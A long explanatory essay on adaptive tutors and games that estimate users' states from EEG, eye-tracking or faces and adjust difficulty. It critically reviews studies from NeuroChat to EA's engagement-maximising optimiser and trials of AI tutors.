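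The last step, deciding how the tutor should respond to a score, is the least settled. Baradari and colleagues first tried giving the model a strategy for each range of scores, but learners differed too much in what they found helpful, so they gave it general guidance and left the rest to the model. They acknowledge that nobody has worked out what a tutor should do differently at 0.3 and at 0.7, and that a high score can also reflect overload, confusion or frustration.

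The wording of the instructions changed the tutor considerably. In early versions, the designers asked the model to optimise for engagement, and it often became casual and upbeat. Its answers suited teaching better when they described the same headband reading as a proxy for cognitive load, meaning the demand on the learner's working memory. Much of the interpretation therefore depends on the instructions, which a designer can change without altering the sensor.

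The design also reduces users' privacy. The paper says that the prototype doesn't transmit engagement data externally, but also describes keeping only the brain recording in the browser and sending the score to the language model's provider with every message.

### What NeuroChat changed

Baradari and colleagues had each participant spend 20 minutes learning about Tyrannosaurus rex and 20 minutes learning about the Taiping Rebellion, one with NeuroChat and the other with an ordinary GPT tutor. They didn't tell participants that either tutor adapted to them. The analysis covers 24 people. (The paper reports recruiting 30 and excluding 7, which would leave 23.)

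EEG engagement was 0.216 standard deviations higher with NeuroChat (p = 0.029). The paper labels this coefficient β, which does not refer to beta waves here. Before the researchers adjusted for session order, the result was weaker (p = 0.063). They had a sensible reason to adjust, because participants said in interviews that they changed their approach once they knew a quiz was coming. Still, whether the result meets the conventional 0.05 threshold depends on this adjustment, which the researchers chose after the sessions.

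Participants learned about as much with either tutor. They scored 61.0% on the quiz after using NeuroChat and 60.7% after using the ordinary tutor, and their essay marks were also close. In interviews, 14 of the 24 described NeuroChat as more lifelike, creative and engaging. Eight preferred the ordinary tutor's structured, textbook style, and one participant complained about NeuroChat, "I don't want it to ask me questions."

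Even the rise in EEG engagement may have had nothing to do with the headband, because NeuroChat and the ordinary tutor had different instructions. NeuroChat's instructions encouraged Socratic questions, analogies and examples, and a more conversational tutor might raise the index without any brain data. Testing this would have required another condition in which NeuroChat received random scores.

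*Evaluating Closed-Loop EEG Feedback for Simulated Prosthetic Vision in Immersive VR* (2026) compared engagement feedback with random feedback. In the study, 22 sighted people searched a virtual desk for everyday objects, seeing it only as the coarse pattern of spots that a retinal implant with a 10-by-10 grid of electrodes might produce. After each of 90 training trials, a coloured screen showed them an engagement rating, from "Crystal Clear" to "Drifting". For 12 people the rating came from their own engagement index, and for the other 10 it was random.

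People who received real feedback reduced their pointing error by 7.2 degrees, compared with 6.9 degrees for people who received random feedback. Real feedback also didn't raise the index itself. Without the random-feedback group, the effect of ordinary practice could easily have been mistaken for a benefit of brain feedback. The result doesn't refute NeuroChat, because the sample was too small to detect anything but a large effect, and showing people a rating is different from rewriting a lesson for them.

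### An eye-tracking game in virtual reality

Szczepaniak and colleagues went further than most researchers by building an estimator, testing it on new people and then letting it control a game. The player destroys blue and yellow cubes, using a pointer of the same colour as each cube. The game gets harder when the cubes appear more often.

In the first experiment, just over 70 people aged 18 to 87 played one-minute levels at four fixed speeds and rated each level "Too Easy", "Just Right" or "Too Difficult". A headset recorded their eyes, and a wrist sensor recorded pulse and skin conductance. A neural network was trained to predict the rating from 28 numbers summarising each 15 seconds of data, 21 of them from the eyes. For people whose data was not used in training, it was right 52.3% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three ratings.

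In the second experiment, 51 people played a version whose speed changed after every level. Players' ratings controlled the speed in half the sessions, and the network's predictions controlled it in the other half. The interval between cubes fell by 0.3 seconds after "Too Easy" and rose by 0.3 seconds after "Too Difficult". After "Just Right" it still fell by 0.1 seconds, so that the game wouldn't become boring. In some sessions, players also summed five spoken numbers while they destroyed cubes.

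The network predicted players' ratings poorly. It matched 36.7% of them, and its accuracy for individual players ranged from 6% to 59%. About 57% of the ratings were "Just Right", so a program that always gave that answer would have matched far more. Part of the shortfall was deliberate, because the researchers trained the network to put more weight on detecting the two extremes.

Yet the games had similar results. Without arithmetic, the network finished at an average interval of 1.76 seconds and the players at 1.79. Szczepaniak and colleagues take this as evidence that the network captured the overall trend in mental load, and argue that a moderately accurate estimator can work well in a responsive loop.

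That conclusion seems too generous. Every session started at 2.6 seconds and had eight levels. A controller that ignored the sensors and always output "Just Right" would shorten the interval by 0.1 seconds seven times and finish at 1.9 seconds, close to where both the network and the players ended up. The experiment didn't test such a controller, so the similar final intervals may come more from the adjustment rule than from the eye-tracker.

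With arithmetic added, the network took players to 1.73 seconds, while players who controlled the difficulty themselves stopped at 1.98. They destroyed 90% of the cubes under the network and 93% under their own control. Scores were about equal once the researchers gave extra credit for difficulty, and players didn't report significantly more frustration under the network. Szczepaniak and colleagues conclude that people underestimate what they can handle when doing two things at once.

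The players seem to have coped with a harder game than they would have chosen, but the sensors may not have detected this spare capacity. The network had a general bias towards "Too Easy" and had not been trained on the arithmetic task, so it might have made the game harder for anyone.

The network may also have been partly detecting how busy the game was, which the software already had data on, rather than how hard the player found it. Its seven most informative measurements all came from the eyes. Most described quick jumps from one point to another, and more cubes give the eyes more places to jump to.

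### Why accuracy falls with new people

Szczepaniak and colleagues cite earlier studies that estimated mental load from eye and body measurements with accuracies of 79%, 88% and 97.8%. Those studies trained and tested their models on data from the same people, which is much easier than estimating mental load in new users, as a product must.

Suppose a model is trained on data from two players. Ann's pupils average 5 millimetres and she finds 80% of levels hard. Ben's average 3 millimetres and he finds 80% of levels easy. The rule "a pupil wider than 4 millimetres means a hard level" will be right about 80% of the time on new levels played by Ann and Ben, but only because pupil width distinguishes Ann from Ben. For a new player whose pupil size is unrelated to how hard she finds the game, the rule is no better than chance.

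The fairer test is to train the model on everyone except one person, test it on that person, and repeat this for each person. Accuracy tends to be lower with this method. One study that Szczepaniak and colleagues cite used it with gaze and skin signals and reached 69.6% in distinguishing two levels of load, where guessing would give 50%. The studies used different tasks, so the testing method can't explain the whole gap, but a high accuracy figure means little unless we know whether the people tested were also in the training data.

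Testing on new people still doesn't guarantee good results in use. The cube game's 52.3% came from unseen people, so their being new doesn't explain the fall to 36.7%. The new arithmetic task probably contributed. Adapting the difficulty may also have made prediction harder, because an agent that controls difficulty well leaves its estimator with fewer easy cases. In the first experiment the speed changed at random, so many levels were clearly too easy or too hard. The adaptive version kept players nearer the middle, where the differences are subtle.

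### Brain signals outside the laboratory

Knierim and colleagues found a similar narrowing when they recorded EEG during a day of real work. They fitted 21 people with gelled sensors around the ears and sent them home to write a thesis or work on a software project. A questionnaire interrupted them three times in each of four one-hour sessions. For comparison, the participants also did mental arithmetic that was too easy, well matched or too hard. Seventeen recordings were usable.

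People reported slightly more intense flow in their own work than in the arithmetic, but their reports varied much less within a session, typically ranging over about 1 point on a seven-point scale, compared with nearly 2 during arithmetic. A detector that can distinguish boring arithmetic problems from impossible ones may therefore have little variation to detect during ordinary work such as writing.

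Theta power showed the expected inverted-U relationship with flow in the arithmetic (p = 0.043 for the curve), but the pattern was weaker at work (p = 0.075). Neither alpha nor beta power alone showed a relationship with flow in either setting. Knierim and colleagues didn't test the engagement index, which combines all three measures, but their results cast some doubt on using it to measure flow. Besides the null results for alpha and beta, theta rose with flow over the lower part of its range, whereas a rise in theta lowers the index.

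A new finding was that flow at work was highest when beta activity was balanced between the two sides of the head. The relationship was fairly strong (p = 0.003), but it came from a dozen comparisons in the work data and didn't appear in the arithmetic. It needs to be replicated before anyone builds a product on it.

Classroom results look better, but they come from very few students. *Preference vs. Performance* (Adusumilli, Giri and colleagues, 2026) reported 83% accuracy with a research-grade headset and 56% with a consumer one. Only 8 of the 37 students wore a headset, and each session had one student with each model, so each figure is based on four students. Different students wore the two models, which makes it hard to attribute the whole gap to the equipment.

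The 83% measures how well the classifier judged whether the teaching format matched the student's stated preference, such as diagrams or hands-on work, not how well it detected engagement. Nearly three quarters of the class preferred hands-on work, so students may often have been moving about when the format matched, and movement changes an EEG recording. In three of the four sessions, the teaching format changed whenever the students' engagement, as estimated from EEG, fell below a threshold. Across all four, 38% of students did better on the test after the lesson than before it, and 41% did worse.

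Estimating these states during conversation is harder still. Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI*, trained a workload detector on EEG recorded during subtraction problems, then applied it to two people taking part in a spelling bee run by a voice chatbot. As the words got harder, estimated workload rose clearly for one person but not reliably for the other. A second detector, tested on two more people, was meant to detect whether a listener agreed with what the chatbot had just said. Its output kept fluctuating even when there was nothing to react to, and the researchers didn't evaluate it further.

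### Reading emotion from faces

An agent can read an emotion from a face only if people who feel the emotion usually make a particular expression, and people who make that expression usually feel the emotion. Psychologists call the first condition reliability and the second specificity. Specificity is easy to overestimate when few people feel the emotion. Most pupils aren't frustrated at any given moment, so those who frown in concentration may outnumber those who frown in frustration. An attention detector can send more mistaken nudges than useful ones for the same reason.

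*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios that covered 13 categories of emotion. Their faces varied a good deal within most categories, although actors should be easier to read than most people because their job is to make feelings visible. Only the expressions for fear, happiness and surprise were even moderately reliable and specific. People who rated the photographs also drew different conclusions depending on whether they knew the scenario.

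A camera may pick up very little evidence of some emotions. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* gives jealousy, envy and regret as examples of feelings that don't appear to have a distinctive facial expression.

The most favourable evidence for inferring feelings from facial movements comes from *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, which recorded people in North America, Europe and Japan as they watched 2,185 emotional videos. Their facial movements were a very accurate predictor of the average feeling each video produced, and had largely the same meaning across cultures. Individuals varied widely, though, and many expressions in Japan were subtler.

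I don't think these results conflict very much, because averages hide the variation between individuals.

A film studio can use viewers' average facial expression to judge whether a trailer frightens audiences, but an AI tutor has to judge a single pupil, whose frown may not mean what a frown usually means. Some laws also restrict emotion recognition, so a designer may not be allowed to use even a good estimate.

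### Combining signals with self-report

If each signal is ambiguous, an agent can combine several. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Attention-Aware Large Language Models*, plans to use EEG and eye-tracking together to sort a chatbot user's attention into five states, including distraction and cognitive overload. The engagement index alone may not separate these two, which call for different responses. An overloaded user should get a simpler answer and perhaps a break, while a distracted user should get a short question to regain their attention.

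Even with more sensors, the agent still needs something to check its estimate against. Zhang plans to ask people to rate their own attention every 30 to 60 seconds during tasks designed to produce each state, and to have two trained raters check the labels. People may tolerate this for a few minutes in a laboratory, but in daily use it would disrupt the concentration that the agent is supposed to protect. Knierim and colleagues note that even occasional questions can interrupt flow.

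Self-reports also contain errors. In the cube game, players seemed to judge difficulty by how many cubes they had missed, without fully accounting for how many had appeared. Szczepaniak and colleagues therefore warn against training estimators only on people's ratings, and say designers must choose between the difficulty that feels comfortable and the one at which people perform best.

How much weight the agent should give a self-report depends on what it is trying to achieve or find out. If it aims for calm or enjoyment, the person's own account is the best available evidence of that state, and the agent shouldn't override it because of a heart-rate reading. If it is estimating whether a pupil could manage harder questions, her opinion is only one piece of evidence, and the best test is to give her a few. Clicks and watch time can't replace self-reports or tests, because people don't always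 use a product the way they would choose to on reflection.

Designers have combined physiological signals with self-reports. *EEG-Based Engagement Monitoring in Cognitive Games* describes a robot-assisted rehabilitation system that adjusted its difficulty using patients' pulse, skin temperature and skin conductance, along with their ratings of their emotions. Baradari and colleagues similarly suggest adding task performance and self-reports to NeuroChat's brain signal.

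Chatbots can get self-reports without an extra interruption because their users are already typing. A message such as "I'm lost" is clear, but "ok" could mean that the user understands, is bored or has given up. An agent could use its sensors to decide when to ask about the user's state, rather than to infer that state. If a learner's index stays low for several replies, the tutor can ask whether the material is too easy or too hard, since the index doesn't show which.

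## Does adjusting difficulty improve enjoyment or learning?

Even a perfect estimate of a player's state is useful only if adjusting the difficulty in response helps. Experiments suggest that adjusting difficulty can make people more absorbed in a game, but its effect on enjoyment is less certain. Its effect on learning depends on how much of the work the agent leaves to the pupil.

### Experiments on enjoyment

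*Adaptation in Digital Games* (Denisova and Cairns, 2015) tested a hidden form of difficulty adjustment on 42 people. They played a short shooting game, aiming to score 300 points in 90 seconds. For 20 players, the clock ran normally. For the other 22, the game checked the score every 20 seconds and sped up the clock if they were ahead or slowed it down if they were behind. Their rounds actually lasted between 72 and 108 seconds, and nobody reported noticing.

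Players with the adaptive clock averaged 121 points on an immersion questionnaire, compared with 113.5 for the others (p = 0.010). The clock accounted for about 16% of the variation in scores. Players with shortened rounds were about as immersed as players with lengthened ones, so extra playing time doesn't explain the result.

Tense players can be immersed in a game without enjoying it. The two groups found the game about equally challenging, so a better match between challenge and skill may not explain why the adaptive clock helped. The lowest score was 258 with the adaptive clock and −106 with the normal one, so the adaptive clock may have worked mainly by saving weak players from a humiliating round.

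Tetris is popular for longer experiments because researchers can set its difficulty with a single number, the speed of the falling blocks. *Human-AI Coordination to Induce Flow in Adaptive Learning Systems* (Juvina, O'Neill and colleagues, 2024) compared an adaptive version with an easy one and a hard one. The easy version hurt performance and the hard version hurt flow, while the adaptive version did well on a score that weighted performance at 60% and flow at 40%.

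Combined scores of this kind tend to favour the middle option. Suppose the easy version scores 40 for performance and 80 for flow, the hard version 80 and 30, and the adaptive version 70 and 70. With performance weighted at 60% and flow at 40%, the totals are 56, 60 and 70, so the adaptive version has the highest total without having the highest score on either measure.

Fung and Jackson, in *When feeling positive is being “in the zone”*, measured positive feeling separately. After a practice session, 144 students played four eight-minute sessions of Tetris. One group played well below the level they had reached in practice, and another played well above it. For a third, adaptive group, the level rose when the player cleared at least five lines and fell when they cleared three or fewer. On a five-point scale of positive feeling, the adaptive group averaged 2.34, the hard group 1.91 and the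 easy group 1.37. The adaptive group's lead was substantial, at 0.62 standard deviations over the hard group and 1.57 over the easy group.

But the researchers had deliberately set the difficulty wrong for both comparison groups. Ordinary Tetris already speeds up as the player clears lines, and many games let players choose the difficulty. The result doesn't show that adaptation is better than either of these.

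A larger and stricter experiment found almost no effect of difficulty. In *Difficulty-skill balance does not affect engagement and enjoyment*, Cutting, Deterding and colleagues (2023) registered their hypotheses, then had 311 adults play a new board game against a computer opponent. The opponent chose its moves to steer each game towards a 15-point win for the player (easy), a draw (balanced) or a 15-point loss (hard). Everyone in the easy group won, 94% of the hard group lost, and the typical balanced game ended within a point of a draw.

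Average enjoyment was 39.3 in the easy group, 38.2 in the balanced group and 37.5 in the hard group. These differences were not significant (p = 0.277), and difficulty accounted for less than 1% of the variation in enjoyment. When players could leave or play again, 20% of the easy group, 29% of the balanced group and 30% of the hard group chose to play again. These differences were not significant either.

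*Objective difficulty-skill balance impacts perceived balance but not behaviour* (Deterding and Cutting, 2023) reports an experiment with 309 players. Changing the balance between the game's difficulty and players' skill changed how balanced the game felt, but not what players did. Caroux and Pujol pooled studies of what makes video games enjoyable and found a significant effect only for music. They found no significant effect for difficulty, although researchers had studied it more than music.

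These results are evidence against the idea that a 50% success rate is the most enjoyable, but they don't show that adaptation is useless. Cutting and colleagues compared three targets for an adaptive agent but had no group with an ordinary opponent, so they didn't test whether adaptation is better than none. Their players were also paid and played an unfamiliar game for only about seven minutes. Novelty may have kept enjoyment high whatever the score.

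### Does adaptation hide a player's progress?

In much larger data sets, players do tend to prefer medium difficulty. *Leveling up fun* (Brändle, Wu and Schulz, 2025) analysed ratings of player-made levels in a puzzle game, a racing game and Super Mario Maker, with between 376,000 and 795,000 votes per game, and found this preference in all three. Super Mario Maker players also liked very easy levels, and they preferred levels about as hard as the creator's label had led them to expect.

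People chose these levels for themselves, and with so many votes even a tiny preference is statistically significant. The results therefore conflict less sharply than they may seem to with the small differences in the board-game experiment.

Brändle and colleagues suggest another explanation for the conflict: people enjoy getting better at something, and medium difficulty usually gives them the most room to improve. The board-game opponent adapted whenever the player improved, and the typical margin changed by no more than one point between the first game and the last. If this explanation is right, an agent that holds players at a fixed success rate may remove part of the fun, because their results stay the same even as they improve.

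Cutting and colleagues raise the same possibility. They found no relationship between improvement and enjoyment, but too few players had improved enough for a good test. An adaptive game could still show players their progress, for example by displaying the level number as it rises.

### Does the player only expect a better game?

Adaptation could also appear to work because people like the idea of it. In *The Placebo Effect in Digital Games*, Denisova and Cairns (2015) told players that the survival game Don't Starve would adapt its world to their performance, when it actually generated the world at random.

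In the first experiment, 21 people played two 20-minute sessions and were told that one was adaptive. Immersion averaged 119.9 in that session and 111.9 in the other. In the second, 40 people played once, and those told about the adaptation averaged 124.2, compared with 116.0 for the rest. The difference was about 8 points in both experiments, compared with 7.5 for the hidden clock on the same questionnaire. The games were different, so the comparison is rough, but a few sentences of instructions seem to have increased immersion about as much as a working adaptive system.

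The players thought they noticed the game adapting. One said the adaptation provided "a safer environment", while another complained that it sent monsters before the player could finish building a fire. Of the 21 people who played both sessions, 11 thought the "adaptive" one was harder and 10 thought it was easier.

The evidence that expectation increases enjoyment is weaker than the evidence that it increases immersion. People who played both sessions rated the supposedly adaptive one as more enjoyable, but they knew which one was meant to be better. Denisova and Cairns write that informed players in the 40-person experiment enjoyed the game more, but the averages they report are 4.25 for those players and 4.60 for the others, and the difference was not significant.

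Expectation can't explain the hidden-clock result, because those players didn't know about the clock. *Player experience and deceptive expectations of difficulty adaptation in digital games* (Denisova and Cairns, 2019) aimed to separate the effect of adaptation from the effect of expecting it. The study assigned 120 people to either the adaptive clock or the normal one. Within each group, a third were told nothing about adaptation, a third were told only that the clock adapted, and a third received a full explanation.

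The adaptive clock again accounted for about 16% of the variation in immersion, and information about it accounted for about 8%. The two effects showed no sign of interacting (p = 0.879), so players who knew about the clock still benefited from it. Players with the full explanation were more immersed than players who knew nothing, although some used the explanation to try to gain extra time. The effect of information also appeared in a second experiment, in which 60 people played a different game for longer.

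A company that advertises adaptive difficulty and then surveys its users will measure the combined effect of the adaptation and the advertising. A fair trial has to tell the groups with and without adaptive difficulty the same thing.

### Is the game simply easier?

Many adaptive systems mostly help people who are struggling, so players may like them only because they make the game easier. Cutting and colleagues describe a large study of an online maths game in which people played longer the easier the game was. A follow-up found that medium difficulty did best only when players had chosen the difficulty themselves. In a study of children learning to read, engagement was the same at success rates of 60% and 80%.

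Making a game easier doesn't reliably please people either. Tetris players whose game was too easy felt worse than those whose game was too hard. Cutting and colleagues report a small link between winning and choosing to play again, but this is hard to reconcile with their own totals. Everyone in the easy group won, yet that group had the smallest share of people who played again.

The bot experiment in *Beyond Asking* included both matching and easing, along with a mismatched profile that no bot survived.

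| Condition | What sets the difficulty | Bots that survived |
|---|---|---|
| True profile | The bot's real traits | 4 of 5 |
| Inferred profile | A language model's estimate of those traits | 4 of 5 |
| Mismatched profile | Traits that don't fit the bot | 0 of 5 |
| Fixed | One setting for every bot | 2 of 5 |
| Easing | A general reduction in difficulty | 3 of 5 |

If easing did as well as the true profile, there would be no need to model the player. If the mismatched profile did as well, the accuracy of the player model wouldn't matter. Comparing the true and inferred profiles shows how much the language model's mistakes worsen the results.

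Matching beat easing by one run, the second-weakest bot's, and that difference could be chance. The comparison with the mismatched condition looks more decisive, but the mismatched levels may have been too hard. Even the expert bot died in them, and an expert should survive a level made for a weaker player.

The same design would work with people and an enjoyment questionnaire. The pilot study in *Beyond Asking* was much more limited. Twelve people each played one level based on their behaviour and one based on their answers to a questionnaire, and everyone got a higher ability score on the behaviour-based level. The scores came from the same language-model system that had profiled the players, and they don't show which level people enjoyed more.

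### Positive feeling and later flow

Good feelings and flow usually rise together, so an agent might reasonably try to produce both, but over time they may conflict. In the adaptive Tetris group, Fung and Jackson found that more positive feeling in one session predicted less flow in the next, in two of the three transitions between sessions. They suspect that positive feeling signals safety and lowers stress, whereas flow needs moderate stress. They didn't measure stress, so this is a guess.

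Their second experiment had 338 students, some of whom switched between matched and excessive difficulty halfway through. The results were mixed. Between the first two sessions, the relationship between positive feeling and flow was negative in every group, including those who found the game too hard, but it wasn't significant in the group with matched difficulty throughout. Between the last two, positive feeling predicted less flow in both groups then playing at a matched level.

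The negative relationship between positive feeling in the first session and flow in the second may also only mean that flow suffers when a person's mood is getting worse, which would not be a reason to avoid cheering players up. The statistical model predicts flow in the second session from positive feeling in both sessions. If two students feel equally good in the second session, the one who felt better in the first has had a fall in mood relative to the other.

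To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one extra point of positive feeling now raises positive feeling in the next session by 0.8 points, and each of those points adds 0.6 points of flow. If the direct effect on later flow is −0.3, the total effect is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.3 = +0.18. Cheering the player up would then increase later flow overall, despite the negative direct effect.

Fung and Jackson advise designers to be cautious about adding things that make players feel good, such as characters expressing emotion. The experiments changed difficulty but never changed mood on its own, so they can't show whether a cheerful character would do harm. An agent meant to improve both mood and flow should measure them separately and over more than the next minute. It could add the character in randomly chosen sessions and measure flow in the next session. If the two goals conflict, someone has to decide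 explicitly which matters more, because a combined score would hide that decision.

### Why easy practice misleads learners

The conflict between how practice feels and what it achieves is much better established in learning. The psychologist Robert Bjork introduced the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice slower or more error-prone but improve later memory. Examples include spreading practice over several days, mixing different kinds of problems, and trying to recall an answer before looking it up.

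Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, had students learn short passages of text. Students who studied a passage four times recalled 83% of it five minutes later, compared with 71% for students who studied it once and practised recalling it three times. A week later, the students who had studied repeatedly recalled 40%, and those who had practised recall remembered 61%. Yet the students who had only reread the passage were more confident that they would remember it.

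An agent that tested these students after five minutes would have chosen rereading, and so would one that relied on their confidence. A difficulty is only desirable if the pupil can overcome it, so an agent should not simply make everything hard. Someone who remembers nothing of a passage gets little from trying to recall it. There is also no universal success rate to aim for. Brändle and colleagues cite a finding that machine-learning models trained by a common method learn best when they are right about 85% of the time, but this is not direct evidence about how children learn.

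Students can misjudge whole lessons in the same way. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning in response to being actively engaged in the classroom*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) studied 149 physics students at Harvard. Each student attended a polished lecture on one topic and an active class on another, where students worked through problems together. They scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on a test after the active class, but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. The two formats differed in more than difficulty, but an agent that chose between them by student ratings would still have picked the lecture, from which students learned less.

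### Trials of AI tutors

AI tutors can remove desirable difficulties by doing the exercise for the pupil. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, tested this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, who practised maths with their textbook and notes, a standard GPT-4 chatbot, or a tutor version of the same model. The tutor's instructions included the correct solutions and teachers' advice about common mistakes, and told it to give hints instead of the answer.

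| | Practice score compared with the textbook group | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% higher | About the same |

Many students had used the standard chatbot to get answers and didn't realise that they had learned less. The tutor version prevented most of the harm. Students who used it did much better in practice, but showed no clear gain in the exam. Similarly, NeuroChat raised EEG engagement but not quiz scores.

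Other trials have been more favourable. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) gave 194 Harvard physics students one lesson with an AI tutor at home and another in an active-learning class. The tutor took students through prepared solutions one step at a time. The typical learning gain was more than twice as large with the tutor, and most students spent less time on the lesson. The result is impressive because active-learning classes are a demanding comparison. But the students were tested straight after the lessons, so the trial didn't measure how much they remembered weeks later, and Harvard students may be unusually good at working alone.

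In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM team at Google and the education company Eedi (2025) describe an exploratory trial with 165 pupils in British secondary schools. Human tutors checked every message the AI drafted and approved about three quarters with little or no editing. Pupils who received this help solved 66% of the first problems on the next topic, compared with 61% for pupils helped by human tutors alone. The result supports supervised AI tutoring, but the difference is small enough that it needs a larger trial.

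None of these trials isolates difficulty adjustment, because the groups also received different explanations or kinds of help. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung et al., 2026) came much closer. Nearly 800 high-school students in Taiwan took a five-month programming course with the same AI tutor. Half worked through the problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the rest, an algorithm chose the difficulty of the next problem based on their earlier work and their conversations with the tutor. The adaptive group scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher on the final exam. That would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th, a modest but worthwhile gain given that only the order of the problems changed.

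### Who benefits, and for how long?

The benefits of adaptive teaching may take a long time to appear. Pane, Griffin and colleagues (2014), in *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale*, studied a course that combined adaptive software with classroom teaching in 147 American schools. They found no significant benefit in the first year. In the second year, high-school students using the course scored about 0.20 standard deviations higher than those in ordinary classes. Teachers may have needed a year to learn how to use it, in which case a short trial would miss the benefit. The software was only part of the course, so the gain can't be attributed to adaptation alone.

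Studies this long are still rare for newer systems. Tripathi and Kapralos report that reviews of AI in education have found mixed learning gains, and that there is little evidence on the long-term effects of AI in educational games. So far, the best evidence that adaptation improves learning shows a modest gain over months among secondary-school students who still had to solve the problems themselves.

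In games, the clearest benefit of adjusting difficulty is greater immersion during sessions of a few minutes, mostly among young adults who volunteered for experiments. Players also enjoy an adjusted game more than one that is far too easy or far too hard, at least over an hour of Tetris, but matching the difficulty precisely to the player seems to add little. Players who would otherwise fail badly probably gain the most. None of the game experiments followed people for weeks, so they can't show whether the benefit lasts once the game is familiar.

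## What changes when the goal is time spent or return visits?

Most of the agents described so far adjust difficulty until they reach a target, such as a 70% success rate, and then leave it alone. An agent built to increase engagement, measured in rounds, minutes or return visits, usually has no stopping point, because its designers count more use as better. It makes a game easier or harder depending on which keeps people playing.

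### Electronic Arts' optimiser

The clearest published case is a system that the games company Electronic Arts (EA) used in several mobile games. *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes the system's goal, equations and results in unusual detail. The system is nearly ten years old, so it is better evidence of how such a goal works than of what EA does today.

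The system describes a player's position with two numbers, the level and the attempt number. A player on her third try at level 40 is in state (40, 3). After each round she either wins and starts the next level, loses and tries again, or leaves the game. EA counted her as having left, or churned, if she didn't play for seven days.

The goal is to maximise the number of rounds she can be expected to play before she leaves or finishes the game:

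R(k,t) = w(1 − cW) · R(k+1,1) + (1 − w)(1 − cL) · R(k,t+1) + 1

- R(k,t) is the expected number of rounds from attempt t at level k onwards.
- w is her chance of winning this round, which the system controls through the difficulty.
- cW is her chance of leaving after a win, and cL is her chance of leaving after a loss.
- R(k+1,1) is the expected number of rounds from her first attempt at the next level.
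- R(k,t+1) is the expected number of rounds from her next attempt at this level.
- The final 1 counts the round she is about to play.

EA estimated the two churn rates from earlier players' records at the same level and attempt. The system ignored everything else about a player, including skill, so two people on their eighth attempt at level 60 got the same treatment.

Collecting the terms that contain w gives:

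R(k,t) = w · [(1 − cW) · R(k+1,1) − (1 − cL) · R(k,t+1)] + (1 − cL) · R(k,t+1) + 1

The term in square brackets does not depend on w, so plotting R against w gives a straight line, which is highest at one end. The best win rate is therefore the highest or lowest the game allows, unless the bracketed term is zero.

Suppose that the chance of quitting is 0.03 after a win (cW) and 0.10 after a loss (cL), and that a player who continues can expect 40 more rounds after a win, R(k+1,1), and 38 after a loss, R(k,t+1). A win is then worth 0.97 × 40 = 38.8 further rounds and a loss 0.90 × 38 = 34.2, so the system makes the level as easy as it can. If the win rate can vary between 0.15 and 0.75, the player can expect about 38.7 rounds at the easiest setting and 35.9 at the hardest, counting the current round.

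The straight line depends on the assumption that difficulty doesn't affect the churn rates. In the model, a player who loses on a nearly impossible board is no more likely to quit than one who loses on an easy board. If nearly impossible boards drive players away faster, the best setting could be in the middle.

The system finds the best settings by working backwards from the end of the game. Winning the last level is worth 0 because there are no more rounds to play, while losing may lead to another round, so the system picks the hardest board for that level.

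To see how much this matters, suppose the last level allows three attempts, the third is worth 1 round and cL is again 0.10.

| Boards on the last level | Expected rounds from the second attempt | Expected rounds from the first attempt | Chance of finishing the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest (w = 0.15) | 1.77 | 2.35 | 35% |
| Easiest (w = 0.75) | 1.23 | 1.28 | 96% |

Hard boards nearly double the number of rounds, but most players never finish the game. (The last column assumes that the third board is as hard as the first two.)

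This result follows from the equations, and Xue and colleagues did not report seeing it in the live game. The game had more than 200 levels, so the problem may have affected few players. They counted rounds partly to avoid the opposite problem, in which an optimiser makes everything too easy and players reach the end too quickly.

### The field test

The game was a match-three puzzle, in which players swap neighbouring pieces to line up three or more of the same colour. Each round started from one of 100 boards, some with many matching pieces already close together. On one level, players won 75% of rounds on the easiest board and 15% on the hardest. The system calculated the best win rate for the player's state, then chose at random among five suitable boards.

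Xue and colleagues wanted to adjust difficulty in a way players couldn't see. Someone retrying a level would notice a lower target score, and the researchers thought this would spoil her sense of accomplishment when she won. Hiding the adjustment also meant that players couldn't object to it.

The control group got random boards, as in the ordinary game. EA gave the optimiser to 10% of players in the first phase, 40% in the second and 70% in the third. The first two phases lasted about a month each, and the third had been running for about four months when the paper appeared.

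| Phase | Increase in rounds, iOS | Increase in rounds, Android | Increase in minutes, iOS | Increase in minutes, Android |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 4.5% | 4.4% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 7.0% | 7.9% | 7.9% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 7.2% | 6.3% | 8.0% | 7.3% |

The increase in minutes matters because players could have played more rounds without spending more time. Revenue didn't change significantly, which Xue and colleagues attribute to the system retaining players who were on the verge of leaving, since such players are less likely to spend money. They didn't report results for enjoyment or wellbeing.

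The test also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the optimisation. If the system mostly picked easy boards, giving everyone easy boards might have worked as well. A third group that always got easy boards, like the easing condition for the bots in *Beyond Asking*, would have tested this.

### Easier games and spending

Many free games sell ways to get past difficult levels, so making the levels easier might reduce sales. Ascarza, Netzer and Runge (2025), in *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games*, analysed a games company's experiment on this question with about 330,000 players of another match-three game. Players could spend coins on "extras" that made a level easier. They had a small free supply of coins and could buy more with real money once it ran out. After every 20th level from level 40 onwards, they reached a "gate", where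 they could either wait five days or pay about a dollar to pass.

The company made boards easier for players in the treatment group who had played fewer than 20 rounds in the past week. The less they had played, the more help they got. Players in the control group kept the usual difficulty. The table shows the results on the first day.

| | Usual difficulty | Easier boards |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds won | 36.8% | 50.9% |
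| Rounds per player | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| Players who returned the next day | 29.5% | 32.2% |
| Rounds in which the player used an extra | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| Rounds with a real-money purchase, per 1,000 players | 5.7 | 6.9 |

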